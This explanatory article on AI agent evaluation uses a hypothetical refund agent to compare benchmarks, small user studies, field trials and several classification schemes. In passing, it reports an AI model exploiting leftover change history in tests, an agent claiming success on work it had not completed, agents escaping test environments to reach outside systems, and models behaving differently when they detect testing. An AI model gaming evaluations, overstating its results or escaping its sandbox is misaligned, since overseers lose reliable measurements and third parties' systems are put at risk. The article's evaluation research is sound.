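# Types of evaluation in AI agent research: benchmarks, small user studies and field trials

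## What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to reach a goal over several steps. It calls tools, reads the results, and acts again on an environment such as a website, a code repository or a company's customer records. An evaluation tests how well the agent does this. Developers run evaluations to decide whether a new version is ready, researchers run them to support the claims in their papers, and public bodies run them to judge risk. The tests range from thousands of automatic runs with no human present to a single week in a working office, so a success rate from one kind of test cannot be assumed to hold in another.

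### Agents and scaffolds

Experts disagree about what counts as an agent. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), reporting on a workshop of over 40 specialists in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, list definitions based on tool use, on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and on continual learning. They prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. A narrower description is more useful for testing. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. The notice focuses on systems whose actions can make lasting changes outside themselves. By that standard, a system that can refund a shop's customers is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the refund policy is not.

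The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, complain that most agent benchmarks conflate the two, so a reader cannot tell which is responsible for the score.

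A hypothetical online shop that sells lamps and furniture builds an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, verifies the customer's identity, and checks the request against the shop's rules, which allow refunds within 30 days and require a manager's approval for amounts over $100. The agent then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to a member of staff.

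### Why an agent is harder to judge than an answer

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares scoring a language model on exam questions to examining an engine, and scoring an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

Part of the difficulty is the number of steps. If a refund takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it completes the whole job only about 60% of the time. An early mistake can also spoil the later steps. If the agent looks up the wrong order, it will process the wrong refund even if it does everything else correctly. Some tests don't capture these effects. Yehudai and colleagues describe static environments, in which the agent predicts the next action from a recording of someone else's session. A wrong prediction doesn't affect the steps that follow, so errors don't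 accumulate.

The agent also changes its environment. It may end with the message "your refund is on its way" when no payment has been made, and a tester who reads only that message can mark a failure as a success. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end.

An agent may also succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. If it handles a given request correctly in three attempts out of four, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 98%, and the chance of three successes is about 42%. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k may matter to a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, while pass^k matters to a shop, because every customer gets one attempt. An average success rate of 75% across tasks doesn't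 show how consistent the agent is, since the agent could always solve three-quarters of the tasks and never solve the rest, or it could be inconsistent on all of them.

The people who interact with the agent are another part of an evaluation. A customer may leave out the order number, change her mind, or lie about a broken lampshade, and her next message depends on what the agent has just written. Tabassi and colleagues regard current simulations of human behaviour as poor proxies for this kind of interaction.

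### Six choices

Whoever designs a test for the refund agent has to settle six things.

Tasks can come from old tickets, the designers' imagination, a program that generates cases, or the people who write in that day. According to Yehudai and colleagues, most good benchmarks combine human and automatic work to create tasks. AppWorld, for instance, builds its tasks around 100 fictitious users and validates the tasks with a program. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a mix of cases where the agent should act and cases where it should not. If the shop tests only valid claims, an agent that pays every claim will get a perfect score.

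The setting can be live or a sandbox, which is a closed copy of a computing environment where the agent's actions are meant to have no outside effect. Testers can reset a sandbox between attempts, but an incomplete reset can distort the results. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history left by earlier attempts. A live setting can't be reset, and any refunds the agent issues cost real money.

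Evaluations also differ in who uses the agent, independently of the setting. Some have no user, only a written request that contains everything the agent needs. Others have a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. Others involve people the researchers recruit, or real customers whose own purchases are affected.

The grader decides whether an attempt succeeded, and it can be a program, a language model or a person. Anthropic sketches a grading plan for a support agent much like this one. A program checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed. Another check confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid no more than $100. The conversation may last at most ten turns, and a language model judges from written criteria whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly. Programs are cheap to run and repeatable but brittle. Claude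 Opus 4.5 was marked as failing one flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automating grading pushes designers towards abilities that a machine can easily score. It recommends checking automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

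An evaluation also needs a comparison condition to show whether a score is good or bad, though some have none. If the agent settles 75% of requests correctly, the shop will want to know how that compares with its staff, the agent's previous version or the old web form.

The last component is the unit of analysis, which is what counts as one independent case. It can be a task, a session, a person or an organisation. If the unit is the task, running 200 tasks five times each produces 1,000 results but only 200 independent cases. Attempts that share a cause of failure, such as a server short of memory, are not independent either.

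### One refund agent, four evaluations

The shop could test its agent in any of the following ways. Italics mark what changes from the column to the left.

| Choice | Benchmark | Study with 12 people | Week on the help desk | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 requests based on old tickets | *Made-up purchases to return* | *Whatever customers bring* | Whatever customers bring |
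| Setting | Sandbox | Sandbox | *Live* | Live |
| User | Nobody | *Recruited people* | *Real customers* | Real customers |
| Grader | Program | *Program, ratings and interviews* | *Staff who read the conversations* | *Auditor who does not know who handled the case* |
| Comparison | Two versions of the agent | *Existing web form* | *None* | *Human staff* |
| Unit | Task | *Person* | *The week* | *Customer* |

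In the benchmark, the engineers run both versions on identical requests, and a program compares the order database with the correct final state. They can repeat the test overnight after every software change.

For the study, each of the 12 recruits returns six purchases, three through the agent and three through the web form. Half of them start with the agent and half with the form. Only the setting stays the same. The researchers learn where people get confused or stop trusting the agent, which a database check could not show. The 72 returns come from only 12 people, so one impatient participant affects six of them.

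During the week on the help desk, staff step in when the agent gets stuck and write down each intervention. The agent might hold 400 conversations, but the week is still only one observation of whether it can run a help desk, because it covers one agent in one shop. All six choices differ from those in the 12-person study, so if the two results differed, the shop could not attribute the difference to any one choice.

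The randomized trial keeps the tasks, setting and users of the live week. Over two months, the shop randomly assigns 4,000 customers, half to the agent and half to its staff, and an auditor checks whether each customer received the right decision. Software companies call this design an A/B test and more often use it to compare two versions of a product. According to Anthropic, such tests measure actual outcomes for users but take days or weeks, need enough traffic, and cover only changes that a team is prepared to deploy.

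### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where testers needed a way to check tests of things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. Suppose 80 of the shop's 200 benchmark requests break the rules and should be refused. An agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged, which is the correct final state for those 80, so it scores 40% for "handling refunds". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case, in which an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Live tests can have the same problem, for example if the shop counts every conversation that ends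 without a complaint as a success, including those where the customer gave up.

Internal validity is the degree to which the thing under comparison caused a measured difference. In medicine, where the term is older, the *Checklist for the qualitative evaluation of clinical studies* links it to confidence that a trial's design, conduct and analysis kept bias out of the comparison. The shop's benchmark loses internal validity if the new version has both a new model and a new scaffold and the engineers credit the model alone. The 12-person study would lose it if everyone used the web form first and learned the refund rules before using the agent. The week on the help desk has no comparison, so a fall in complaints could be due to the agent or to a quiet week in February.

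Random assignment is the best protection because it makes the two groups of customers alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. It is incomplete because once the agent takes half the requests, the staff have a shorter queue and probably answer faster than before. The trial then compares the agent with staff whose workload it has halved, so it may understate what the shop gained.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. *How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials* traces the idea to the methodologists Cook and Campbell and divides it into two questions: whether a result carries over to people outside the sample, and whether it carries over from the experimental setting to everyday practice. Both are in doubt for the shop's 12 recruits, who may be younger than its customers and have not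 spent their own money on a lamp. The randomized trial settles the question of everyday practice for this shop in these two months. The agent might perform differently in a shop with looser rules, in the week after Christmas, or after the supplier replaces the underlying model. Replacement of the model is a concern for agents more than for drugs, because a drug does not change partway through its use.

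### Size and realism

Sample size and realism are separate properties of an evaluation, though people often confuse them. The shop's four tests cover every combination. The benchmark is large and artificial, the 12-person study is small and artificial, the week on the help desk is small and real, and the randomized trial is large and real. The randomized trial is also by far the most expensive to get wrong.

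A larger sample gives a more precise success rate, but only for the kind of task tested. If the agent solves 75% of 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way; with 2,000 similar tasks it shrinks to about two. If nine of 12 recruits succeed, the rate is also 75%, but the plausible range runs from roughly 47% to 91%. If every test request is a tidy paragraph with the order number in it, the extra 1,800 tasks don't show how the agent handles real customers who send blurry photographs. A week on a live support desk may show that the agent can cope with an angry customer, but include too few such cases to show how often it does.

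The sample size needed depends on how small a difference the testers want to detect. Anthropic suggests that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough early in development, when each change to an agent tends to have a large effect. Testing a mature agent that improves by one point at a time requires far more tasks.

### What the names usually mean

Researchers ordinarily use "benchmark" to mean a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on every agent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* treats automated benchmarks as one type of evaluation that cannot meet every objective. In a small user study, typically no more than a few dozen people use the agent on tasks that the researchers arrange. A field trial is a planned test with the users, setting and stakes that developers built the agent for. It compares work with the agent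 to work without it or with another version.

Researchers often use these terms more loosely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but acknowledges that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. "Trial" is even more ambiguous. To a medical researcher it means a comparative study with patients, but in the glossaries of both Anthropic and the International Network it means one attempt at one task, so a paper that reports 500 trials may have involved no people. Tabassi and colleagues use "field testing" to cover controlled pilots, monitored trials with real users and even red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Several of these need no comparison group. Some labels also depend on details of procedure. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe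 in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that the same task can change type when a language model replaces expert graders.

"Real-world" may be the least informative label. Psychologists have long used "ecological validity" for a similar idea, and *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* finds that they apply the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, data and even theories, often without defining it clearly. Researchers could call a test of the refund agent a real-world evaluation because the requests came from old tickets, the participants were real shoppers, or the agent paid out real money.

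## Schemes for classifying evaluations

Several groups have sorted evaluations into defined types so that readers know what a label such as "real-world" covers. These schemes come from AI research, a standards agency, literature reviewing, economics, medicine and law, and they sort evaluations by different properties. For example, a shop's week-long trial of an AI agent on its help desk is the most demanding kind of test under one scheme but only a preliminary to the proper test under another.

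### Five levels and five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues published a scheme in May 2026 for tests of what AI systems are capable of. Its five levels run from cheap automatic tests of narrow skills to tests that take a great deal of human labour. Applied to the refund agent, they look like this:

1. Single-turn question answering. The model answers "Can a customer return a lamp after 35 days?" and a program marks the answer.
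2. Open-ended chat. The model replies to a customer with a complicated complaint, and a grader judges the reply.
3. Outcome-only agent benchmark. The agent handles 200 requests in a sandbox, and a program checks the order database at the end.
4. Agent benchmark with log analysis. The agent does the same work, and the testers also study the record of how it did it.
5. Open-world evaluation. The agent runs a live help desk for a week, and researchers read closely what it did.

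Moving from level 3 to level 4 changes nothing for the agent. If the shop's engineers run the benchmark on Friday and analyse the transcripts on Monday, the same 200 runs move up to level 4.

The choice of grader can change a test's type. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long tasks from professional work, for expert reviewers to grade by hand. Kapoor and colleagues observe that in this form it resembles an open-world evaluation. Most published results, however, come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis and graded by a language model. That version is much more like an outcome-only benchmark, so a reader needs to know who or what did the grading to classify a reported GDPval score.

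Since the boundaries blur, especially at the upper end, Kapoor and colleagues add five dimensions:

- Openness: does the agent work with live users, services or platforms?
- Complexity and duration: would a person need days or weeks for the task, with many steps that depend on each other?
- Number of tasks: are there few enough to inspect each one closely?
- Human intervention: may people help the agent past obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test?
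- Method of evaluation: do the testers rely mainly on reading the logs, or on one aggregate score?

None of the five criteria determines the classification alone. Anthropic's model Claude played a Pokémon game and a team of Claude agents wrote a C compiler, both in sandboxes. Kapoor and colleagues still count these as open-world evaluations because each was one long task that people assessed qualitatively. A live setting is not sufficient either. Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, which produced real results, but the main purpose was to repair the browser. Kapoor and colleagues treat such work as an evaluation only if someone systematically and publicly documents what the agent did.

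The week-long help desk test is open, lets staff step in, and ends with staff reading the conversations. The other two dimensions, the number and length of tasks, depend on what counts as a task. Running the help desk is one task that lasts a week, but if each refund is a task, there are 400 of a few minutes each, and the test looks more like a large benchmark run live. The shop has to say which it meant to test before anyone can classify the result.

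Neither the 12-person study nor the randomized trial fits any of the five levels. The trial is open, but it has thousands of short tasks and ends in one aggregate comparison. The 12-person study is about how people get on with the agent, while the scheme includes people mainly as live users in the background or as helpers when the agent gets stuck. That omission is reasonable for a scheme about capability, because Kapoor and colleagues are asking a different question from a shop deciding whether to replace a web form. They want to know the most an agent can do under favourable conditions, since a rare success today may be common in a year.

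### Three testing levels at NIST

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme classifies tests by their purpose. The three levels in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) are model testing, red teaming and field testing. Model testing confirms that an application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application's safeguards fail and record the conditions under which they fail. Field testing examines how regular use of the application affects people, including how often they encounter harmful or helpful information and what they intend to do about it.

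Every application has to go through all three levels, so they are parts of one evaluation rather than alternatives. For the refund agent, an engineer would first send a short script of refund requests. Red teamers would then try to persuade the agent to refund a lamp bought two years ago. Finally, ordinary people would use it to return purchases. ARIA's pilot covered chat applications, but the plan allows any software behind the chat window, including agents.

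NIST (2025) includes imagined tasks in what it calls "field testing". The glossary to its pilot report defines this as a level that evaluates "what happens when human testers interact with applications in realistic settings", and explains "realistic" as use that might occur in the real world. NIST asked the testers to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal, plan a trip, or learn about a television series without finding out how it ends. They picked the dish, destination or series themselves and could exchange as many messages as they liked. They then reported in a questionnaire how likely they would be to cook the recommended meal, but they did not have to cook it.

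ARIA's field testing used recruited people acting out set scenarios, so in the terms used here it is a small user study. Of the shop's four tests, it most resembles the one with 12 recruits and made-up purchases. NIST's planning documents make this fairly clear. The pilot plan uses the phrase "quasi-real world conditions", and *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental environment that simulates the contexts of deployment. But a reader who sees only the phrase "field testing" in a summary will probably imagine something else. Unlike Tabassi and colleagues, ARIA also separates red teaming from field testing.

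The scenarios are also proxies for the risks that interest NIST. The television task represents keeping dangerous or private information from people who should not have it, because NIST will not run tests with real personal data. The meal planner represents the risk that a system serves some groups worse than others, and the travel task the risk that it confidently states falsehoods. Proxies let NIST reuse the same set-up for years. However, a realistic conversation about *Friends* supports a claim about hazardous biology only if a system protects both kinds of information in the same way. This is a question of construct validity, so it cannot be resolved by adding more testers.

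### How ARIA's pilot combined its levels

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, NIST's report on the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), states that five organisations submitted seven applications. Seven annotators reviewed 508 dialogues from the three levels. NIST then converted the annotations and questionnaire answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable. It published example scores for three applications and warned against comparing them, because each application did a different task.

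Application A, a travel planner, scored 0.72 in model testing, 2.88 in red teaming and 2.36 in field testing. Its overall score was 2.88. A developer who ran only the scripted model test would have seen almost nothing wrong.

Application B discussed television series and was supposed to withhold spoilers. It scored 2.29 in model testing, 3.55 in red teaming and 4.29 in field testing, so it performed worse with people seeking ordinary help than with people trying to break it. Its overall score was also 4.29.

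The order was reversed for Application C, the meal planner, which scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Its overall score was 6.30.

In each case the overall score equals the worst of the three levels. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the final step of the calculation takes the maximum, while earlier steps mostly take averages. Taking the maximum makes some sense for a measure of risk, because good behaviour with polite users should not cancel out bad behaviour with hostile ones. But it also means that the three overall scores come from different types of evaluation: A's from red teaming, B's from field testing and C's from scripted prompts. If NIST added a fourth level, each application's score could only rise or stay the same.

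The rule gives a lot of influence to whichever level produces an extreme score. Application C's 6.30 is based on a script of eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores behind it come from small samples and carry directly into the total. They offer three explanations for the gap between the script's results and the field testers' results. The testers may have missed faults that trained annotators spotted, which would count against the field test; the model may handle automated single messages badly; or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals, which would count against the script.

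The levels also differ in whose scores they include. Red teaming and field testing average the annotators' scores with the testers' own. Model testing uses only annotators' scores, since an engineer typically ran the script and there was no user to ask. The difference affects Application B, whose field testers gave it 5.00, the middle of the scale, while annotators who read the same kind of dialogue gave it 3.58. If only annotators' scores had counted, B's worst level would have been red teaming, at 3.75, and the classification of its main weakness would have changed.

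Greenberg and colleagues had 19 field testers and 51 red teamers and have not yet estimated the uncertainty in the scores, so they use the results to describe applications rather than rank them. NIST has continued with the approach, and in September 2026 it published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of such an evaluation.

### Codebooks in literature reviews

Reviewers of research have to classify studies that others designed and sometimes described badly. They use a codebook, which is a list of categories with rules for doubtful cases, and the rules can matter more than the categories.

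Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, reviewed 348 studies in which researchers replaced one decision-making component of an agent, such as the one that chooses a tool or decides when to stop. They classified each study by how far the new component's decisions had consequences. Suppose the shop builds a component that decides when the agent should ask a manager. In a static test, the component predicts which old tickets needed a manager. In a replay, it is run on recorded conversations, and the engineers note where it would have interrupted. Simulated runs belong to the same category as replays. In an online comparison, the agent uses the component while it works, so asking a manager needlessly delays the refund, and failing to ask when necessary lets a bad payment through.

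Many papers contain more than one type of evaluation. A paper might base its main result on recorded conversations and end with a short demonstration of the agent at work. A reviewer who coded the highest level present would classify it as online. Zhang and Chang used language models to extract the codes from the full texts of 208 of the 348 studies, and the rule for these was to code the evidence behind the paper's main claim. Their final codes put 54 studies in the static category, 61 in replay or simulation and 229 in online comparison. The other four gave too little information to classify.

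About two-thirds of the studies therefore had an agent act on the changed decisions, but these "online" studies did not necessarily involve live customers. Zhang and Chang accept evidence about task outcomes from a working agent in a deterministic tool environment, so the shop's sandbox benchmark would qualify. The type of evaluation also varies with the component. Static evaluations made up 33 of the 84 studies on selecting tools or similar options, but only three of the 49 on components that monitor the agent and intervene. It is easy to check a choice of tool against an answer key, whereas the value of an interruption depends on what happens next.

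Classifying an evaluation by its setting does not show what the researchers measured. Zhang and Chang looked more closely at 94 comparisons and diagnostic results from 42 studies, which they picked for the purpose and do not present as a representative sample. Of the 94, only 33 had an agent carry out the changed procedure and measured the result for the task. Another 49 had a narrower endpoint, such as whether the agent loaded the right skill. One system in their collection, BoR, offers the agent a shortlist of tools whose length adapts to the request. When the shortlist contained the right tool, the agent chose it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a fixed list of five. But the share of requests that ended correctly was lower, at 71.7% compared with 73.3%, because the adaptive list contained the right tool on a different set of requests. A codebook that records setting but not endpoint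 would give both comparisons the same code.

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *ReviewPilot*, a system of agents that screens papers and extracts information from them, and tried it on research about how people interact with language models. The system categorized 752 studies. Its codebook allowed one or more labels for each study's method: controlled experiment, interview or think-aloud session, survey, field deployment, technical evaluation without users, and "other". Allowing several labels accommodates studies that don't fit neatly into single-label schemes. In the shop example, the 12-person study is a controlled experiment with interviews, and the randomized trial is both a controlled experiment and a field deployment.

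The coding rules counted people who only rated a system's outputs as participants. If two of the shop's staff graded the benchmark by hand, it would therefore have two participants, although nobody used the agent. In the biomedical half of the same project, Xue and colleagues instead used a separate yes-or-no field for evaluation by clinicians or other experts. A table of "user studies" compiled with the first rule could include graders and customers in the same column.

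Coders also make mistakes at this boundary. The researchers inspected 11 of the papers on human-computer interaction and corrected three values. Their corrections included restoring participant counts and separating experiments on people from evaluations of agents. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it cannot be used to estimate the error rate for the other studies.

### Field experiments in economics

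Economists had a similar argument about the word "field" two decades earlier. Harrison and List (2004) responded in *Field Experiments* with a classification that other social scientists still use. Its six factors can each come from the field or the laboratory: the people, the information they bring with them, the goods, the task, the stakes and the environment. An experiment can be natural in some of these and artificial in the rest, much as an evaluation can rate high on some of Kapoor and colleagues' dimensions and low on others.

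Harrison and List distinguished four types of experiment. A conventional laboratory experiment uses student subjects, an abstract task and rules imposed by the experimenter. An artefactual field experiment keeps the abstract task but replaces the students with people from the population of interest, such as professional traders. A framed field experiment adds real context to the goods, the task or the information that people can use. In a natural field experiment, people do their ordinary activities in their usual setting and do not know that they are in an experiment.

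This scheme does not cover the shop's benchmark, which has no human subjects, or the week on the help desk, in which the shop makes no comparison. If the 12 recruits are adults who shop online, their study is a framed field experiment, even though it takes place in a sandbox with made-up purchases. If they are students taking part for the ten dollars, it falls between the laboratory and framed types. Harrison and List accept that some studies will not fit neatly into any of their categories.

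They add a condition about awareness to the AI schemes. The shop's randomized trial is a natural field experiment only if the customers don't know about it. A notice on the first screen asking for consent would make it a framed field experiment, even with the same customers, purchases and agent. The notice might also change the result, because customers who agree to take part in a test are probably more patient with machines than those who decline. On this reading, METR's trial of experienced software developers working on their own projects was a framed field experiment, because the developers knew that METR was timing them.

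The same condition can apply to AI agents, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent in their App Store experiment that it was being evaluated. They reasoned that awareness is mainly a problem for tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, whereas an agent that completes a task has shown that it can. This reasoning applies less well to how the agent goes about the task, and they suspect that their own instructions encouraged it to avoid asking for help.

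### Early live evaluation in medicine

Medicine classifies evaluations by their place in a sequence. For AI systems that advise doctors, testing on stored data and large comparative trials were already well-established stages. *DECIDE-AI* (2022), a reporting guideline by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, treats small, early, live evaluation as a separate stage between them. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, and was developed through two rounds of consultation, each with more than 100 experts.

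Under the guideline, an evaluation is "live" only if the decisions made in it directly affect patient care. If a hospital lets a system make recommendations that no doctor sees, and later compares them with what the doctors did, the system is running in "shadow mode" and the evaluation is not live. The shop could do the same by having an agent record its decisions on real requests as they arrive, while the staff settle each case. That would be a "real-world" test under a loose definition of the term, although no customer could lose money because of the agent's decisions.

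One reason for a separate stage is that many systems had performed well on stored data, but few had shown a benefit to patients. A small live study exposes few patients to errors that stored data did not reveal. It also shows whether doctors understand the advice and follow it only when they should, and it lets developers change the system before a large trial fixes the version under test. Researchers following the guideline should therefore report changes made to the system during the study, agreement between the system and its users, errors and their consequences, and how people learned to use the system.

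This stage doesn't require a control group, so it is the best fit for the shop's week on the help desk. Under *DECIDE-AI*, the shop would record every case in which staff overruled the agent and every rule the engineers changed on Wednesday. It would use the results to decide whether the two-month trial is safe and worth running, but not to conclude that the agent is better than the staff.

The same week ranks at the top of Kapoor and colleagues' levels but in the middle of medicine's, because the two schemes have different purposes. One successful week can show that an agent is able to run a help desk, which may be the most informative result available for forecasting capabilities. But it doesn't establish what matters for a decision about thousands of customers, including how often the agent fails and whether the alternative is worse.

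The medical scheme needs one adjustment before it suits agents, because it covers systems that support a decision, and a doctor normally decides whether to act on their advice. The refund agent pays the money itself, so its first live week carries risks that such a medical system would not. Having a member of staff approve each payment would avoid those added risks, but the shop would then be evaluating a different arrangement from the one it hopes to use.

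### Testing under the EU AI Act

In law, the duties that apply depend on how a test is classified. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) defines "testing in real world conditions" as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. Such testing does not count as putting the system on the market or into service if the testers meet the Act's conditions.

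The Act sets considerable conditions for testing high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. Outside a regulator's own testing scheme, the developer must get the authorities' approval for a test plan, register the test, and normally get informed consent from the people involved. The test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Hardly any evaluations in AI research papers would meet these conditions, and most do not have to, because the agents they test are not high-risk under the Act.

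An ordinary refund agent would probably not be high-risk either. Under the definition, though, the legal type depends on purpose as well as setting. If the week on the help desk has no connection with checking conformity to the Act, it may count as the first week in which the shop has put the agent into service, however carefully the staff take notes. Readers of AI papers may also misunderstand the Act's term "regulatory sandbox", which refers to a programme under an authority's supervision that can include tests on real people, rather than to an engineer's sandbox, which is closed off from the world.

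The Act also exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service, although other EU law still applies. But the Act states, "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Before release, the exemption therefore fairly clearly covers a benchmark in a sandbox but not a live trial with customers.

It became less clear in 2026, when agents that AI companies were testing got out of their test environments and reached outside systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that some lawyers argue the exemption means the Act does not cover such testing.

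The text of the Act can be read either way. One argument for applying the exemption is that the companies set up these tests as simulations, and a test that extends beyond its simulation is hard to describe as a trial of the system "for its intended purpose". The argument against is that the agents reached real systems belonging to other people, and the exemption is limited because tests outside the laboratory can affect people who never agreed to them. It may also matter whether the model was already in service, for customers or inside the company, since the exemption covers only the period before that. The main question is whether to classify a test by the setting its designers planned or by the setting in which the agent ended up acting. The scientific schemes do not settle this either. Kapoor and colleagues come closest, because they require a record of what the agent did.

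### The refund agent under seven schemes

The schemes are most consistent in how they classify the benchmark, which nearly all of them either place at an early or artificial stage or leave out, and least consistent on the week on the help desk. "Field" has the least consistent meaning of any word in the table below, since it covers recruits with imaginary purchases in one row and requires unsuspecting customers in another. The entries for the week and the trial also depend on facts that papers often omit, such as what counts as one task, what the customers knew and why the developer ran the test.

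| Scheme | Benchmark | Study with 12 people | Week on the help desk | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels of capability tests | Outcome-only agent benchmark, or one level higher if testers analyse the logs | No clear place | Open-world evaluation, if the week is one task | No clear place |
| NIST's ARIA | Model testing | Field testing | No exact match, as customers are not recruited testers | No exact match |
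| Scoping review of 348 studies | Online comparison | Online comparison | Online, but without a comparison | Online comparison |
| ReviewPilot codebook | Technical evaluation without users | Controlled experiment and interview | Field deployment | Controlled experiment and field deployment |
| Harrison and List's field experiments | Outside the scheme | Framed field experiment, if the recruits are ordinary shoppers | Not an experiment | Natural field experiment, if customers do not know of it |
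| DECIDE-AI's stages | Before live use | Before live use | Early live evaluation | Large comparative trial |
| EU AI Act | Laboratory or simulated testing | Laboratory or simulated testing | Real-world testing or ordinary service, depending on purpose | Real-world testing or ordinary service, depending on purpose |

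## Benchmarks

Researchers usually quantify an agent's ability with benchmarks because, ideally, only the agent differs between tests.

### One run from start to finish

SWE-bench is a family of coding benchmarks whose designers copied the tasks from the histories of real software projects. The version called SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects in the programming language Python. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the grading works and reproduces several tasks. One concerns usernames in Django, a toolkit for building websites, and an agent's attempt at it would go roughly like this:

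1. Task. The agent receives the text of a bug report, which points out that Django accepts usernames with an invisible line break at the end.
2. Starting state. The agent gets a copy of Django's code from just before the project fixed the bug. It can't see the tests that will decide the result.
3. Actions. The agent searches the code for the username rule, opens the file, and tries a name that ends in a line break. It finds that the rule ends in a dollar sign, which in Python leaves room for one final line break, and replaces the dollar sign with a stricter marker.
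4. Final state. The agent stops, leaving behind a changed copy of the code.
5. Grader. A program runs two sets of tests on that copy. One set failed on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other set passed before and should still pass. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.
6. Average. The testers do the same for the other 499 tasks and report the share solved. If the agent solves 400, it scores 80%.

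The grader ignores the agent's own claims of success, because an agent can submit work without having solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in every trial but, according to an outside check, solved only 44% of them.

### Top scores in late 2026

SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark in the same family, uses the same kind of grading on longer tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

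Terminal-Bench, in which agents work by typing commands into a computer terminal, has gone through several versions. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), updated on 1 October, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra was second with 87.3%. Version 3.0 is much harder. In the Terminal-Bench team's first published results for it, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 34.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 33.8%. By September, OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, already listed a version 4.0. Readers therefore can't tell whether a Terminal-Bench score is good without its version number and date.

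### The arithmetic of a score

A success rate is an estimate. Its standard error indicates how far it would typically stray if the designers had happened to pick other tasks of the same kind. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent solves 80% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points and a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has only 74 tasks, so a score of 34.4% has a standard error of up to 5.5 points and a margin of up to 11. Each task is worth 1.35 points, and the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 differ by less than half that.

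Running each task several times reduces the effect of random variation in the agent's performance on that task, but not the effect of which tasks the designers happened to choose. Testers should therefore average the scores from each task's attempts first and then calculate the standard error across tasks.

Comparing two agents task by task often helps more. Suppose the lamp shop's old refund agent solves 75% of its 200 benchmark requests and the new version solves 80%. If the engineers treat these as two unrelated samples, the five-point difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points and could easily be luck. But both versions faced the same requests. If both succeed or both fail on 180 of them, the new version alone solves 15, and the old version alone solves five, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

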